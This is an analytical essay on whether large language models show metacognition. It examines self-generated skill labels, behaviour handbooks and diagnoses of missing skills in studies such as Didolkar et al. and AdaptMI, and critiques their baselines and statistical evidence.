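# Whether language models show metacognition: evidence from self-generated skill labels and self-assessment

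## What metacognition is and what a model would have to do to show it

Metacognition is monitoring, knowing about or regulating one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, often in children and students. In the past few years, a growing number of computer scientists have asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have it too. Those who think so point out that a model can name the skill a problem requires and predict, better than chance, whether it will solve the problem. Sceptics reply that a model could do both without knowing anything about itself.

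One maths question shows where they disagree. The area and perimeter of a certain triangle are the same number. What is the radius of its inscribed circle, the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides? The answer options range from 2 to 6.

A good language model will solve the problem by using the fact that a triangle's area is half its perimeter times the radius of its inscribed circle, so the area and perimeter are numerically equal only when the radius is 2. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which skill the question needs. It produced the label "understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation", which it later grouped under the broader heading "understanding_of_triangles". A model can also be asked, before it attempts the question, how likely it is to get the answer right, and it will give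 a probability, such as 95%.

Of these answers, the solution is about triangles, while the percentage appears to be about the model, since a ten-year-old facing the same question ought to give a lower one. The skill label could be about either the question or the model, because the same words can have both meanings. It may mean that the question requires knowledge of triangles, which any maths teacher could say without knowing anything about GPT-4. Or it may mean that the model will use knowledge of triangles to answer, which is a claim about its own reasoning.

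The percentage is also hard to interpret. A model could arrive at 95% because the question is short and standard, and people generally find such questions easy. It would then be predicting how easy the question is, even though its answer is phrased as a claim about itself. Most of the disputes concern whether such answers draw on any information from the model itself.

### Knowledge, monitoring and control

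In an early definition from 1976, the developmental psychologist John Flavell described metacognition as knowledge of one's own cognitive processes or of anything related to them. His examples include noticing that you find A harder to learn than B, and realizing that you should check C before believing it.

Metacognitive knowledge is what a thinker knows about its own abilities, its strategies and when each strategy applies. Schraw and Moshman (1995), in *Metacognitive Theories*, divide it into declarative, procedural and conditional knowledge. A student revising for a history exam has some of each. Her declarative knowledge includes facts about herself as a learner, such as that she forgets dates but remembers arguments. Her procedural knowledge includes how to make flashcards and test herself with them. Her conditional knowledge includes when and why to use a strategy, such as flashcards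 for dates but practice essays for the causes of a war. College students showed conditional knowledge in a study by Lorch and colleagues that Schraw and Moshman describe. They distinguished ten kinds of reading situation by their demands and chose different strategies to suit them.

People can't always put metacognitive knowledge into words. Children use knowledge of their own thinking that they can't express, and adult experts struggle to describe their expertise. So a model that fails to name its strategies might still know something about them. The scope of Schraw and Moshman's definition is a bigger problem, because it includes what people know about their own cognition "or about cognition in general". By that standard, anyone who has read a book on memory has metacognitive knowledge, even if they learned nothing about themselves. A language model could meet the definition the same way,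 since its training data includes a great deal of writing about cognition.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) are not much concerned with where a model's metacognitive knowledge comes from. They remark that it might be a special case of knowledge about the world, and their framework for testing AI systems covers what a system can accomplish and deliberately leaves out how. That is reasonable for measuring capabilities, since people also learn many facts about themselves second-hand, such as their blood type. But it leaves open the sceptics' question of whether a model's statements about its reasoning depend on that reasoning.

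Monitoring means judging how one's own thinking is going, and control means changing what one does because of that judgement. The standard account comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They split cognition into an object-level, which does the work (reading, memorising, recalling), and a meta-level, which keeps a model of that work. In monitoring, information flows up to the meta-level, while in control it flows down to start, continue or stop some piece of work. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Two heads of department discussing their departments are therefore not an example of a meta-level and an object-level, since neither is above the other.

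Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, also uses a student preparing for an exam to distinguish cognition from metacognition. Reading, filling gaps and memorising are cognition, while monitoring and controlling those activities are metacognition. In Nelson and Narens's version, the student decides how well she needs to know each item, judges after each attempt how well she knows it, and stops when her judgement reaches the target. If it falls short, she picks another strategy from a mental library, which includes estimates of how fast each strategy works on each kind of material. These estimates are conditional knowledge, and she uses them directly to control her studying.

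A person's judgement of their own learning can be badly wrong and still guide what they do. Nelson and Leonesio told students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, and on the test the students recalled 49%. The students were monitoring their learning and acting on the result, but doing it poorly. A model's overconfidence therefore doesn't prove that it has no metacognition.

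A system can also have either monitoring or control without the other. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) applies Nelson and Narens's framework to language models, and separates systems that receive information about their accuracy but don't adjust from systems that apply the same policy to right and wrong answers. A student who can tell that they don't know a chapter well but doesn't study it further is monitoring without control. Rereading every chapter three times, however well they know each one, would be control without monitoring, as would a chatbot adding "I may be mistaken" to every answer.

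Nelson and Narens relied mainly on people's reports about themselves, but they treated those reports as behaviour that needs explaining rather than taking them at face value. They studied self-reports the way a specialist in optics studies a telescope, to learn what it shows correctly and what it distorts. Language models' self-reports need this treatment even more than students' do, because the models learned to talk about thinking from text in which people talk about theirs.

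### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word-fragment that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer one fragment at a time. Training adjusts the function's internal constants, called weights, over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the term "language model" more broadly, to include models that also handle images, computer code and commands to other software.

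Between reading its input and producing its output, the model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Unlike the weights, these change from one question to the next. Any sign that the model is about to get the triangle question wrong would be in its hidden states, which an observer who has only the question cannot see. Researchers say that a model has privileged access to itself if it can use such information.

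Researchers can change what a model does in several ways. They can put a few solved problems in the prompt (the text the model receives) before the new one, which affects the model without changing its weights and works only while the examples are there. They can have the model write out its steps before it answers, a technique called chain of thought, in which each step becomes part of the input for the next. Or they can change the weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples.

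Chain of thought complicates any test of self-knowledge because anyone can read the written steps. A model that rates its own written solution may only be assessing the text, as a teacher would assess a pupil's work. Fine-tuning also complicates the test, because a model trained to predict its own scores may have learned to draw on its hidden states or may just have learned which questions are hard.

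A test of metacognition also has to specify what counts as "the model". Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools and tracks its progress. Suppose the harness asks for a confidence figure and sends every question with a low figure back for another attempt. That loop includes both monitoring and control, but a programmer wrote the control part. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, though they concede that this is odd, like deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. When the question is what a model knows about itself, the model should be credited only with what it does itself, not with what the harness does.

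### One word, several meanings

In their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find that language model researchers haven't agreed on what metacognition is, and they date the word's rise in this literature to 2023. Many papers use it for simple reflection and revision, in which a model writes an answer, reviews it and writes another. Li and colleagues mean the ability to judge competence from internal representations. Lv and colleagues mean assessing whether a model knows something, while Lu and colleagues focus on a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Bilal and colleagues group self-reflection, self-assessment and control of thinking under the term "meta-thinking". Fleig-Goldstein uses "meta-reflection" for the capacity to maintain performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change, and wants observable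 signs of the change in strategy as evidence.

These definitions require different evidence. Consider a model that correctly states that it knows how to find the radius of an inscribed circle. It passes on Lv's definition. On Li's, it passes only if the statement came from its internal representations, which we can't tell from reading the statement. On Fleig-Goldstein's, the statement isn't evidence of metacognition until the model has switched methods under changed conditions. A claim that models do or don't have metacognition is therefore close to meaningless unless we know which test was used.

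Didolkar and colleagues define metacognition particularly broadly. Their definition covers reasoning about one's own cognitive processes and also about "learning-relevant properties of information or data", a phrase that goes back to Flavell. Needing knowledge of triangles is surely a learning-relevant property of a question, so a sensible skill label is metacognition almost by definition. Without that phrase, the definition would require evidence that the label is true of GPT-4's reasoning. This stronger claim is the one that makes the work interesting. Liu and colleagues also take a broad view, so as to cover everything called metacognition, though they warn against mistaking simple reflection for it.

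We can test a model for metacognition without deciding whether it is conscious. Metacognition can occur without awareness, as Liu and colleagues point out, and much of an adult's planning and checking is too automatic to report. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) cite an experiment in which rats showed how sure they were of a decision by how long they would wait for a food reward. Researchers can check whether rats wait longer after correct decisions without knowing what the waiting is like for the rat.

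### What would count as evidence

To show metacognitive knowledge, a model would have to describe its own abilities and strategies accurately, and its description would have to differ if those abilities or strategies were different. Suppose a weak model and a strong one both label the triangle question "understanding_of_triangles" and both forecast 95%. Those answers may be sensible, but they carry little information about either model.

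A model would show monitoring if its confidence were higher on questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong, for reasons beyond how hard the questions look to everyone. It would show control if it acted on that judgement, for example by checking its work, using a calculator or declining to answer, and did so when its confidence was low rather than on every question. Some researchers also require second-order computation, meaning processing that represents the model's own states rather than merely using them. Steyvers and Peters suspect that language models may not do this unless their design or the prompt makes them.

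Didolkar and colleagues think skill labels already reveal metacognitive knowledge, since GPT-4 can name the skills it applies and the names help models solve problems. A more cautious view is that models monitor their own knowledge, but only to a limited degree. Steyvers and Peters find the research on this mixed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. A skeptical view is that the models' reports come from general knowledge about problems, learned from training text, rather than from self-knowledge.

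One can accept the deflationary answer for skill labels and still think that a model draws on its own states when it reports confidence. The evidence on labels and on confidence comes from different experiments with different controls, so there is no reason to expect the same answer for both.

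## The case that skill labels reveal knowledge of one's own reasoning

Didolkar and colleagues collected thousands of skill labels from GPT-4, including the one for the triangle question. They wanted a catalogue, in GPT-4's own terms, of the skills it uses on maths problems. Such a catalogue is very hard to extract from a model's weights, and outsiders can't see GPT-4's weights, so the researchers decided to "just go ahead and ask it".

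A model can produce a plausible label for almost anything, so Didolkar et al. (2024) also tested whether GPT-4's skill labels were useful. They sorted solved problems by these labels. GPT-4 then picked a fitting label for each new problem and received solved problems with that label as examples. It got more problems right with these examples, which they take as evidence that the labels are relevant to how it reasons.

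GPT-4 wrote its list of skills without being given one to start from, and the list is much finer than the headings, such as algebra and geometry, that came with the problems. Examples chosen by these labels help more than examples chosen by heading, which would not happen if two problems with the same label had no more in common than two problems under the same heading. So GPT-4 can tell, at least roughly, which problems call for the same method, and it can put this into words. In a student, we would call that conditional knowledge. Didolkar and colleagues cite research on teaching in which students got better at maths when their metacognitive knowledge improved, and they see their own results as the same effect in a model.

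The last step of this argument is weak because a rise in accuracy doesn't establish that GPT-4 uses the method it names. The labels could still describe only the problems, not how GPT-4 solves them.

### Skills as units of ability

The idea that a language model's ability is made up of skills owes a lot to *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023). Arora and Goyal, who both later worked on the labelling experiment, wanted to explain why, as models get larger and train on more text, they gain many abilities at about the same time.

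The theory assumes that an unknown process produces each piece of text from a few randomly chosen skills, and that a reader needs those skills to understand it. For example, to work out who feared violence in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader needs grammar and some knowledge of councillors and demonstrations. A model's competence at a skill is the share of simple multiple-choice questions it answers correctly about texts that need that skill.

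Their main result is that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 400 trillion possible combinations of four, far more than the training text could cover. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must be combining skills that never appeared together in training.

The theory does not require a list of the skills. Arora and Goyal believe that models have learned many skills that nobody has named, and asking GPT-4 for labels is one way to name some of them. Other researchers infer skills from test scores instead of asking the model. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes two such analyses. One found three underlying abilities across 27 tasks, and the other found eight across 44. GPT-4's list for maths alone is much longer, but it relies on the model's own report.

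In Arora and Goyal's theory, the skills a text requires don't depend on who reads it, and only competence differs between models. A skill label in their sense therefore describes the text, and would describe GPT-4 only if it came with something more, such as an estimate of the model's competence.

### From 5,000 labels to 117

The experiment used two standard sets of problems. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, about 7,000 to draw examples from and 1,300 to test on. MATH has competition problems, which its makers divided into seven topics, with 7,500 for examples and 5,000 for testing. The experiment changed only GPT-4's prompts, not its weights. The main results are from GPT-4-0613, which OpenAI released in June 2023 and newer models have long since surpassed.

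GPT-4 first gave each example problem one skill name, with a reason. The name had to be very descriptive and written in lower-case letters with underscores, so that a program could use it as an index entry. GPT-4 produced about 500 names for GSM8K and about 5,000 for MATH, which is too many to be useful. With 5,000 names for MATH's 7,500 problems, at least half of the names must each apply to only one problem. The first label for the triangle question, for example, is accurate, but it mentions the circle's radius as well as the triangle, so hardly any other question will share it.

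GPT-4 therefore grouped similar names and named each group, which left 22 skills for GSM8K and 117 for MATH. It then relabeled each example problem with a skill from the shorter list. The triangle question got the label "understanding_of_triangles".

The new label no longer mentions the circle, although the solution depends on how a triangle's area relates to its inscribed circle. A label about triangles can cover almost any triangle problem. One that Didolkar and colleagues print under a similar label, "triangle_geometry_skills", involves finding the ratio of the two areas created by a line that cuts an angle in half. Its solution would be little help in finding the radius of the circle.

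The lists also contain duplicates, which is odd for a catalogue of one model's skills. The one for GSM8K includes both "multiplication_and_addition" and "addition_and_multiplication", and both "percentage_calculation" and "percentage_calculations". The 117 skills for MATH are the sum of seven separate lists, from 11 skills for probability to 23 for intermediate algebra, so GPT-4 seems to have grouped skills within topics that people had already set up. Ratio and proportion appears in three of the seven lists. If these were GPT-4's own skills, I would expect one entry for ratios, unless GPT-4 handles them differently in geometry than in algebra, which the experiment didn't test.

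The last step in building the collection was to store the problems, with solutions from the datasets, under their labels as skill exemplars. At test time, GPT-4 received a new question and the list of skills, with a sample question for each, and chose one skill. A program then picked eight exemplars of that skill at random and put them in the prompt, and GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and answer.

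One test question was to compute sin 210°. The worked examples that GPT-4 saw included sin 510°, tan(−3645°) and the tangent of an angle in a right triangle. GPT-4 correctly answered −1/2, whereas with examples from the same broad topic it had made a basic trigonometry mistake. But sin 510° is practically the same problem with a different number, so a worked solution to it would help almost anyone compute sin 210°, whatever they knew about their own thinking.

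### What the labels added

| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | Correct | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 questions) | Plain chain of thought | 42.2% | 0.7 |
| | Complex examples | 50.30% | 0.7 |
| | Same topic | 50.31% | 0.7 |
| | Same skill label | 53.88% | 0.7 |
| GSM8K (about 1,300) | Fixed examples | 93.00% | 0.7 |
| | Random examples | 92.87% | 0.7 |
| | Same skill label | 94.31% | 0.6 |
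| MATH, writing programs (500) | Four programs | 52.0% | 2.2 |
| | Three with same skill label, one program | 59.32% | 2.2 |
| | Seven with same skill label, one program | 62.00% | 2.2 |

Didolkar and colleagues report a headline gain of 11.6 points on MATH from using skill labels over plain chain of thought. This gain measures how much the whole method improves on an ordinary prompt, but it is the wrong measure of what GPT-4 knows. Using examples from the same topic, with topics assigned by people, already raises the score to 50.31%. About 70% of the gain is therefore available without any labels from GPT-4, and the labels can account for at most the remaining 3.6 points.

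The 42.2% is also unreliable as a baseline, because Didolkar and colleagues probably didn't measure it. Their table gives only a total score for plain chain of thought, with no scores by topic. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already listed GPT-4 at 42.20%, also with no scores by topic. The next GPT-4 entry in that paper's table, for a prompt with complex examples, has the same score in every topic as the complex-examples row in Didolkar and colleagues' table. These matches are hard to explain unless both of Didolkar and colleagues' rows came from earlier work.

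*Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the complex-examples score, which is 50.3% on MATH with GPT-4. Zheng, Liu and colleagues first posted the paper in April 2023, two months before GPT-4-0613 came out, so they may have used an older version of the model. They also had the model always choose its most probable next word, while Didolkar and colleagues allowed some randomness. I wouldn't expect this second difference to raise the skill-label score, since randomness tends to hurt accuracy if anything. But because the set-ups differ, we can't tell from the gap between the two scores exactly what the labels contributed.

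The comparison with topic labels is cleaner. The scores for topic labels differ from those in the earlier papers, so Didolkar and colleagues presumably ran this condition themselves, with the same model and settings. Skill labels beat topic labels in all seven topics, with margins from 2.3 points in geometry to 5.2 in algebra.

The labels very probably helped, because the 3.6-point gap on MATH is larger than chance would usually produce. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the score would typically move with a fresh set of similar questions. On MATH this is 0.7 points for each score and about 1.0 for the difference between two scores, less than a third of the gap.

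### Why they helped

The obvious explanation for the gain is that 117 skills divide the problems more finely than seven topics. A topic in MATH has over 1,000 example problems on average, while a skill has about 64, so examples that share the question's skill label will usually be more like it than examples that share only its topic. A maths teacher who sorted the problems into 117 groups might have produced the same gain, or a larger one. Didolkar and colleagues didn't test a human list of that length, and their MATH results don't include examples chosen by similarity alone.

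The paper compared skill labels with Retrieval-RSD on GSM8K, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model. Retrieval-RSD turns each problem into a list of numbers and picks the examples whose numbers are closest to the question's. It scored 76.8%, against 82.03% for skill labels, a gap of over three standard errors, which is too large to be a fluke of sampling. This is the paper's best evidence that the labels do more than find similar problems. Still, it only shows that the labels beat one measure of similarity, and a better measure might have closed the gap.

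A gain of 3.6 points is also not unusual for a change of prompt. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's score on MATH from 50.3% to 53.9% without skill labels. They added the model's previous answer to the question as a hint ("the answer is near to 6") and asked again until it gave the same answer twice in a row. Prompts can evidently improve a model's maths in different ways, and you can't identify the cause from the size of the improvement.

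On GSM8K, GPT-4's gain from skill labels is much weaker evidence. Using the labels beat using random examples by 1.4 points and fixed examples by 1.3, or 19 and 17 questions out of roughly 1,300. The standard error of each difference is about one point, so chance could easily account for either. Because the methods were tested on the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might show a clearer result, but it can't be done from the totals alone. When Didolkar and colleagues broke the scores down by skill, their method beat random examples on 11 of 18 skills. If each skill were equally likely to favor either method, a result at least that good would occur about a quarter of the time.

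GPT-4 already scored 93% on GSM8K with the usual examples, so there was little left to gain. The labels may also not be very informative, since labeling a grade-school word problem "addition" hardly narrows down how to solve it. The score rose to 95.38% when GPT-4 answered each question five times and the most common answer was used, but part of that rise is due to the voting.

### Writing programs and solving other problems

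Didolkar and colleagues also tried skill exemplars with program-aided language models (PAL), a method in which the model writes a short Python program and a computer runs it to get the answer, which protects against arithmetic slips by the model. The standard PAL prompt had four example programs. The researchers replaced three of them with text solutions that matched the question's skill label and kept one program to show the format. The score rose from 52.0% to 59.32%, and to 62.00% with seven matching text solutions and one program.

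It's rather surprising that solutions in prose would make a model better at writing programs, and it suggests that seeing the right mathematical idea matters more than seeing it in code. The exact gain is unclear, because Didolkar and colleagues report 7.52 points in their text but their table implies 7.32. Neither number can come from one run on exactly 500 questions, where scores move in steps of 0.2. The discrepancy is small compared with the standard error of the difference, which is about 3.1 points. This gain is a little over two standard errors, and the larger gain, with seven matching solutions, is over three.

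Again, the baseline came from earlier work. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) has the same 52.0% for PAL on 500 MATH questions, with identical scores in the topics it lists. More importantly, no version of the experiment used text solutions from the same topic or random ones, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from GPT-4's labels and how much from mixing prose with code. The prompt with the highest score also had twice as many examples as the baseline.

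The labels were useful beyond the problems they came from. Didolkar and colleagues used their GSM8K exemplars on six other sets of word problems and did better than plain chain of thought on all six, though by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. They used the original, very specific labels for this, because the grouped ones worked less well on these problems. So the most useful level of detail depended on the test. That makes sense if the labels are a way of sorting problems, but it would be odd if they were an inventory of GPT-4's skills, because GPT-4 was the same model in every test. GPT-4's labels also helped a weaker model, Mixtral, which makes it harder to say whose skills they describe.

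### One label per question

Didolkar and colleagues' method gives each question a single label, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The triangle question requires knowledge of circles as well as triangles, and most competition problems combine several ideas. The simplification fits awkwardly with Arora and Goyal's theory, in which the interesting ability is combining skills. Didolkar and colleagues suggest that a model could build a hierarchy of skills and assign several to each question, but leave that for later work. Their method also needs a strong model to produce the labels.

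Didolkar and colleagues give an example in which prompting by skill led to a wrong answer. Asked how many diagonals a convex hexagon has, GPT-4 labeled the question as counting and number theory. When its prompt included examples of that skill, it used a sensible method. It counted the diagonals from each corner, multiplied by six, and halved the result because every diagonal has two ends. But it counted four diagonals from each corner instead of three, and got 12. With examples from the question's topic, it had found the right answer, 9. Didolkar and colleagues call the mistake an error in a secondary skill, meaning that GPT-4 could count but got a property of hexagons wrong.

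To check how common such errors were, the researchers then had GPT-4 sort the mistakes in its solutions into main-skill errors, secondary-skill errors and calculation errors. Skill exemplars reduced all three compared with topic examples. The researchers had expected the drop in main-skill errors and see it as support for their account that the label leads the model to the right skill.

I find this less persuasive than they do. If labels work by pointing GPT-4 to the right skill, it isn't clear why they should also reduce arithmetic slips. Examples that closely resemble the question could plausibly reduce every kind of mistake. The sorting also depends on which skill GPT-4 picks as the main one. One sample question in its instructions is how many prime numbers are in a particular row of Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. The sample answer lists primes as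 the main skill and Pascal's triangle as secondary, but it could just as well be the other way round.

In another, more telling example, GPT-4 had to find the logarithm of 125 to the base ∛5, that is, the power to which you raise the cube root of 5 to get 125. The answer is 9, because the cube of ∛5 is 5 and the cube of 5 is 125. GPT-4 correctly labeled the problem "logarithmic_and_exponential_skills" and received solved problems of that kind, but it still answered 3, as it had when given topic examples.

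Here GPT-4 named the right skill but couldn't apply it correctly. It would have given the same label to a logarithm problem that it was about to get right. A student who recognises a logarithm question may also know that she tends to get them wrong, so she should check her answer. GPT-4's label identifies the skill a problem requires but not how reliably GPT-4 applies it, and only the latter would be knowledge about GPT-4 itself.

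## What models gain from naming skills in their own and others' solutions

GPT-4 chose its label for the logarithm problem before solving it, so the label couldn't depend on how the solution went. Two attempts at the same question may go wrong in different places, and a good label for a finished solution would identify where. Labelling solutions therefore comes closer to reflecting on reasoning. It may show metacognition when a model labels its own solution, but labelling another model's solution requires knowledge of maths, not self-knowledge.

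### Turning solutions into behaviours

In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model describe its own solutions to reduce repeated work. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, often rederive the same formula in one problem after another. A model that wrote the formula down once could look it up later.

In the experiment, R1-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek, first solves a problem and writes out its reasoning. Given the question and that solution in a second prompt, it assesses whether the reasoning is sound, which known techniques the solution should have used, and which new ones would help with similar problems. In response to a third prompt, it turns these reflections into behaviours, which are named, reusable one-line instructions. A program stores them in a "behavior handbook" and later adds the relevant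 ones to the prompt for a new question.

One of these behaviours, "behavior_inradius_calculation", gives the method for the triangle question. Its instruction is "Use r = Area/s to find the inradius of a triangle", with a note that s is the semi-perimeter, or half the perimeter. This is more useful than the label "understanding_of_triangles" because it tells the solver what to do. But the formula is in geometry textbooks, and the behaviour contains no information about R1-Llama-70B. The paper's examples include plenty of general advice, such as to check units, but no notes about the model itself, such as "you often count the same case twice, so check".

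R1-Llama-70B is describing its own reasoning here, which makes it a candidate for metacognition. However, the second prompt hands the solution back as ordinary text, and a different model with the same prompt would have the same evidence. The prompt also asks what the solution should have used but didn't, so a behaviour need not describe anything that the model did. (Whether the written solution matches the model's internal computation is a separate question.)

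### Three uses for the handbook

The first use of named skills is to save tokens, the words and word-fragments that a model writes. Didolkar and colleagues built a handbook of 785 behaviours from 1,000 MATH training questions and tested it on 500 others with R1-Llama-70B and Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba. Each prompt included behaviours from the question's topic. For the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition, they drew 1,457 behaviours from 60 questions from 2022 and 2023, with 16 solutions each. A program then picked the 40 behaviours most similar to each question from 2024 and 2025. The models used up to 46% fewer tokens in their reasoning, with similar or better accuracy.

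The handbook saved many tokens, even though it made the prompts longer. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the researchers compared the handbook only with having no handbook. A sheet of formulas from a textbook might have worked just as well. Qwen3-32B also saved tokens using behaviours that R1-Llama-70B had written, so a model can benefit from behaviours it didn't write.

One solution written with the handbook does look like monitoring. The problem is to find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. R1-Llama-70B is about to add the cases where each die shows a 5, which would count a double 5 twice, but it catches the mistake, cites the behaviour for avoiding it, and changes course. The paper doesn't show whether the model would have caught the mistake without the handbook.

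The second use, self-improvement, comes closest to a person learning from their own mistakes. R1-Llama-70B attempted each AIME 2024 question with a limit of 2,048 tokens, extracted behaviours from its attempts, and tried the question again with those behaviours in the prompt. In the critique-and-revise baseline, the model read its earlier attempt and revised it. Using the behaviours gave up to 10% higher accuracy than this baseline when the limit for the second attempt was 16,384 tokens.

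This comparison is uneven. The behaviours came from 16 attempts at each question, while the baseline had only one, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain. The baseline also kept the old attempt in the prompt, where its mistakes could mislead the model again. A better test of self-knowledge, which the researchers didn't run, would be to have a second model write behaviours from the same 16 attempts and check whether they helped R1-Llama-70B less.

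The third use is training. R1-Llama-70B wrote solutions with behaviours in its prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned four other models on those solutions. These models did better on the AIME, at nearly every token limit, than copies fine-tuned on R1-Llama-70B's ordinary solutions. The solutions written with behaviours were only slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones (44.4% correct, against 42.7%), so the behaviours probably helped by improving how the solutions were written. But the four models wrote none of the behaviours themselves, so their improvement isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

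### A stronger model marks a weaker one's work

Choosing examples that match the skills a question requires helped GPT-4, but it does little for small models. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (*AdaptMI*, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 53.0% on MATH with examples chosen this way and 52.8% with the same five examples for every question. They suspected that small models need help only on questions that are hard for them, and that the help should address the mistakes they make.

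In both AdaptMI and AdaptMI+, a small model first answers each question with a fixed set of examples, and a separate model, trained to score the steps of a solution, flags the weak answers. In AdaptMI, the small model then retries the flagged questions with examples of the skills each question requires. In AdaptMI+, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini first reads the weak answer and names the skills missing from it, and the new examples cover only those skills. The difference in performance between the two versions measures how much GPT-4o-mini's reading of the answer adds.

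| Correct on MATH (%) | Fixed examples | AdaptMI | AdaptMI+ | Most common of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.4 | 44.1 |

AdaptMI+ beats the fixed examples by 2 to 6 points. Plain AdaptMI, which uses only the labels of the questions, achieves about two-thirds of the average gain. AdaptMI+ also reads the answers, which adds 1.2 points on average, but on MATH the difference is clearly larger than chance only for Llama-3.2-1B. For three of the five models, taking the most common of five answers, which requires no labels, does almost as well as AdaptMI+.

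Both versions also give the small model a second try at questions it probably got wrong. That alone could raise its score, since it has few correct answers to lose. He and colleagues also tried random examples, which helps separate this effect from the benefit of the skill labels. In algebra, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 44.8% of the flagged questions right with fixed examples, 53.9% with random ones and 55.1% with skill exemplars, so random examples gave nearly all of the gain. Across MATH as a whole, though, random examples didn't help (21.9%, against 24.1% with fixed ones), while skill exemplars raised the score to 31.2%. The labels therefore seem to pick out useful examples, at least in some topics.

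GPT-4o-mini's diagnoses are less impressive as written feedback. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B written criticism and hints in place of examples, it scored 74.4%, no better than with the fixed examples. One of the diagnoses they print is partly wrong. The question involves adding up terms of the form 1/(a(a + 1)) in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), and the small model wrongly replaced each term with (a + 1)/a. GPT-4o-mini correctly marked the solution as wrong, but it blamed a claim about a different sum that the solution doesn't make. Of the three missing skills it named, "understanding_of_fractions" fits the mistake quite well, but "number_theory" is just the topic of the question.

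In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025), He, Panigrahi and colleagues found that a list of a model's missing skills can also guide its training. GPT-4o-mini again read a small model's weak answers and listed the skills missing from them. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on problems that needed those skills, either chosen from the MATH training set or written by a stronger model.

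One example from He and colleagues shows how a label for a solution can differ from a label for a question. The question is about an ellipse whose shape depends on a number k. The small model reached an equation that is true only when k is 2, simplified it wrongly, and concluded that k could be anything. A label for the question would be about ellipses, but GPT-4o-mini named "Solving Equations" as the missing skill, and the new practice problem was a plain equation. The diagnosis is sensible but incomplete, because the small model had also swapped the ellipse's two axes earlier, in a step that He and colleagues mark as correct.

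This study has a control that the 2024 labelling experiment lacked on MATH. The researchers used a program to measure how similar problems were to the ones the small model found hard, and built training sets of the same size from the similar ones. The table gives MATH scores after training on each kind of set.

| Correct on MATH (%) | Before training | Chosen by similarity | Chosen by missing skill | New, by similarity | New, by missing skill |
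|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 46.0 | 51.5 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.8 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

Training sets chosen by missing skills beat those chosen by similarity in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 6.1 points. This is good evidence that skill labels capture something a general measure of similarity misses. The comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from reading the small model's answers, because no training set was chosen using only the skills the hard questions required.

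The labels also depend heavily on which model assigns them. When asked to check its own missing-skill labels, GPT-4o-mini judged only 70% of them correct, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 43% of them. He and colleagues consider this substantial agreement given how fine-grained the skill list is, but Claude did not name most of the skills that GPT-4o-mini found missing.

He and colleagues describe both methods as using the stronger model's metacognition. But GPT-4o-mini is describing another model's reasoning, based on a written answer, and the small model doesn't describe any reasoning. He and colleagues suggest that a model could one day act as its own teacher, which would at least make it a candidate for metacognition, but they didn't try it.

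### Agents that write their own skills

By 2026, many AI agents were using written "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with code, that are longer than a skill label or a behaviour. Agents can also write these skills, which allows a fairly direct test of whether a model knows something about its own reasoning that isn't in the record of its work. If it does, its own notes on that record should help it more than another model's notes.

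*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this comparison. A model attempted tasks such as editing spreadsheets, fixing software and searching the web. Then either that model or another read the record of those attempts and wrote a skill, which the first model used on new tasks. Five models each attempted tasks and wrote skills, across five kinds of task. Skills the models wrote from their own attempts raised their scores by 2.4 points on average, and skills other models wrote from the same attempts raised them by 2.6.

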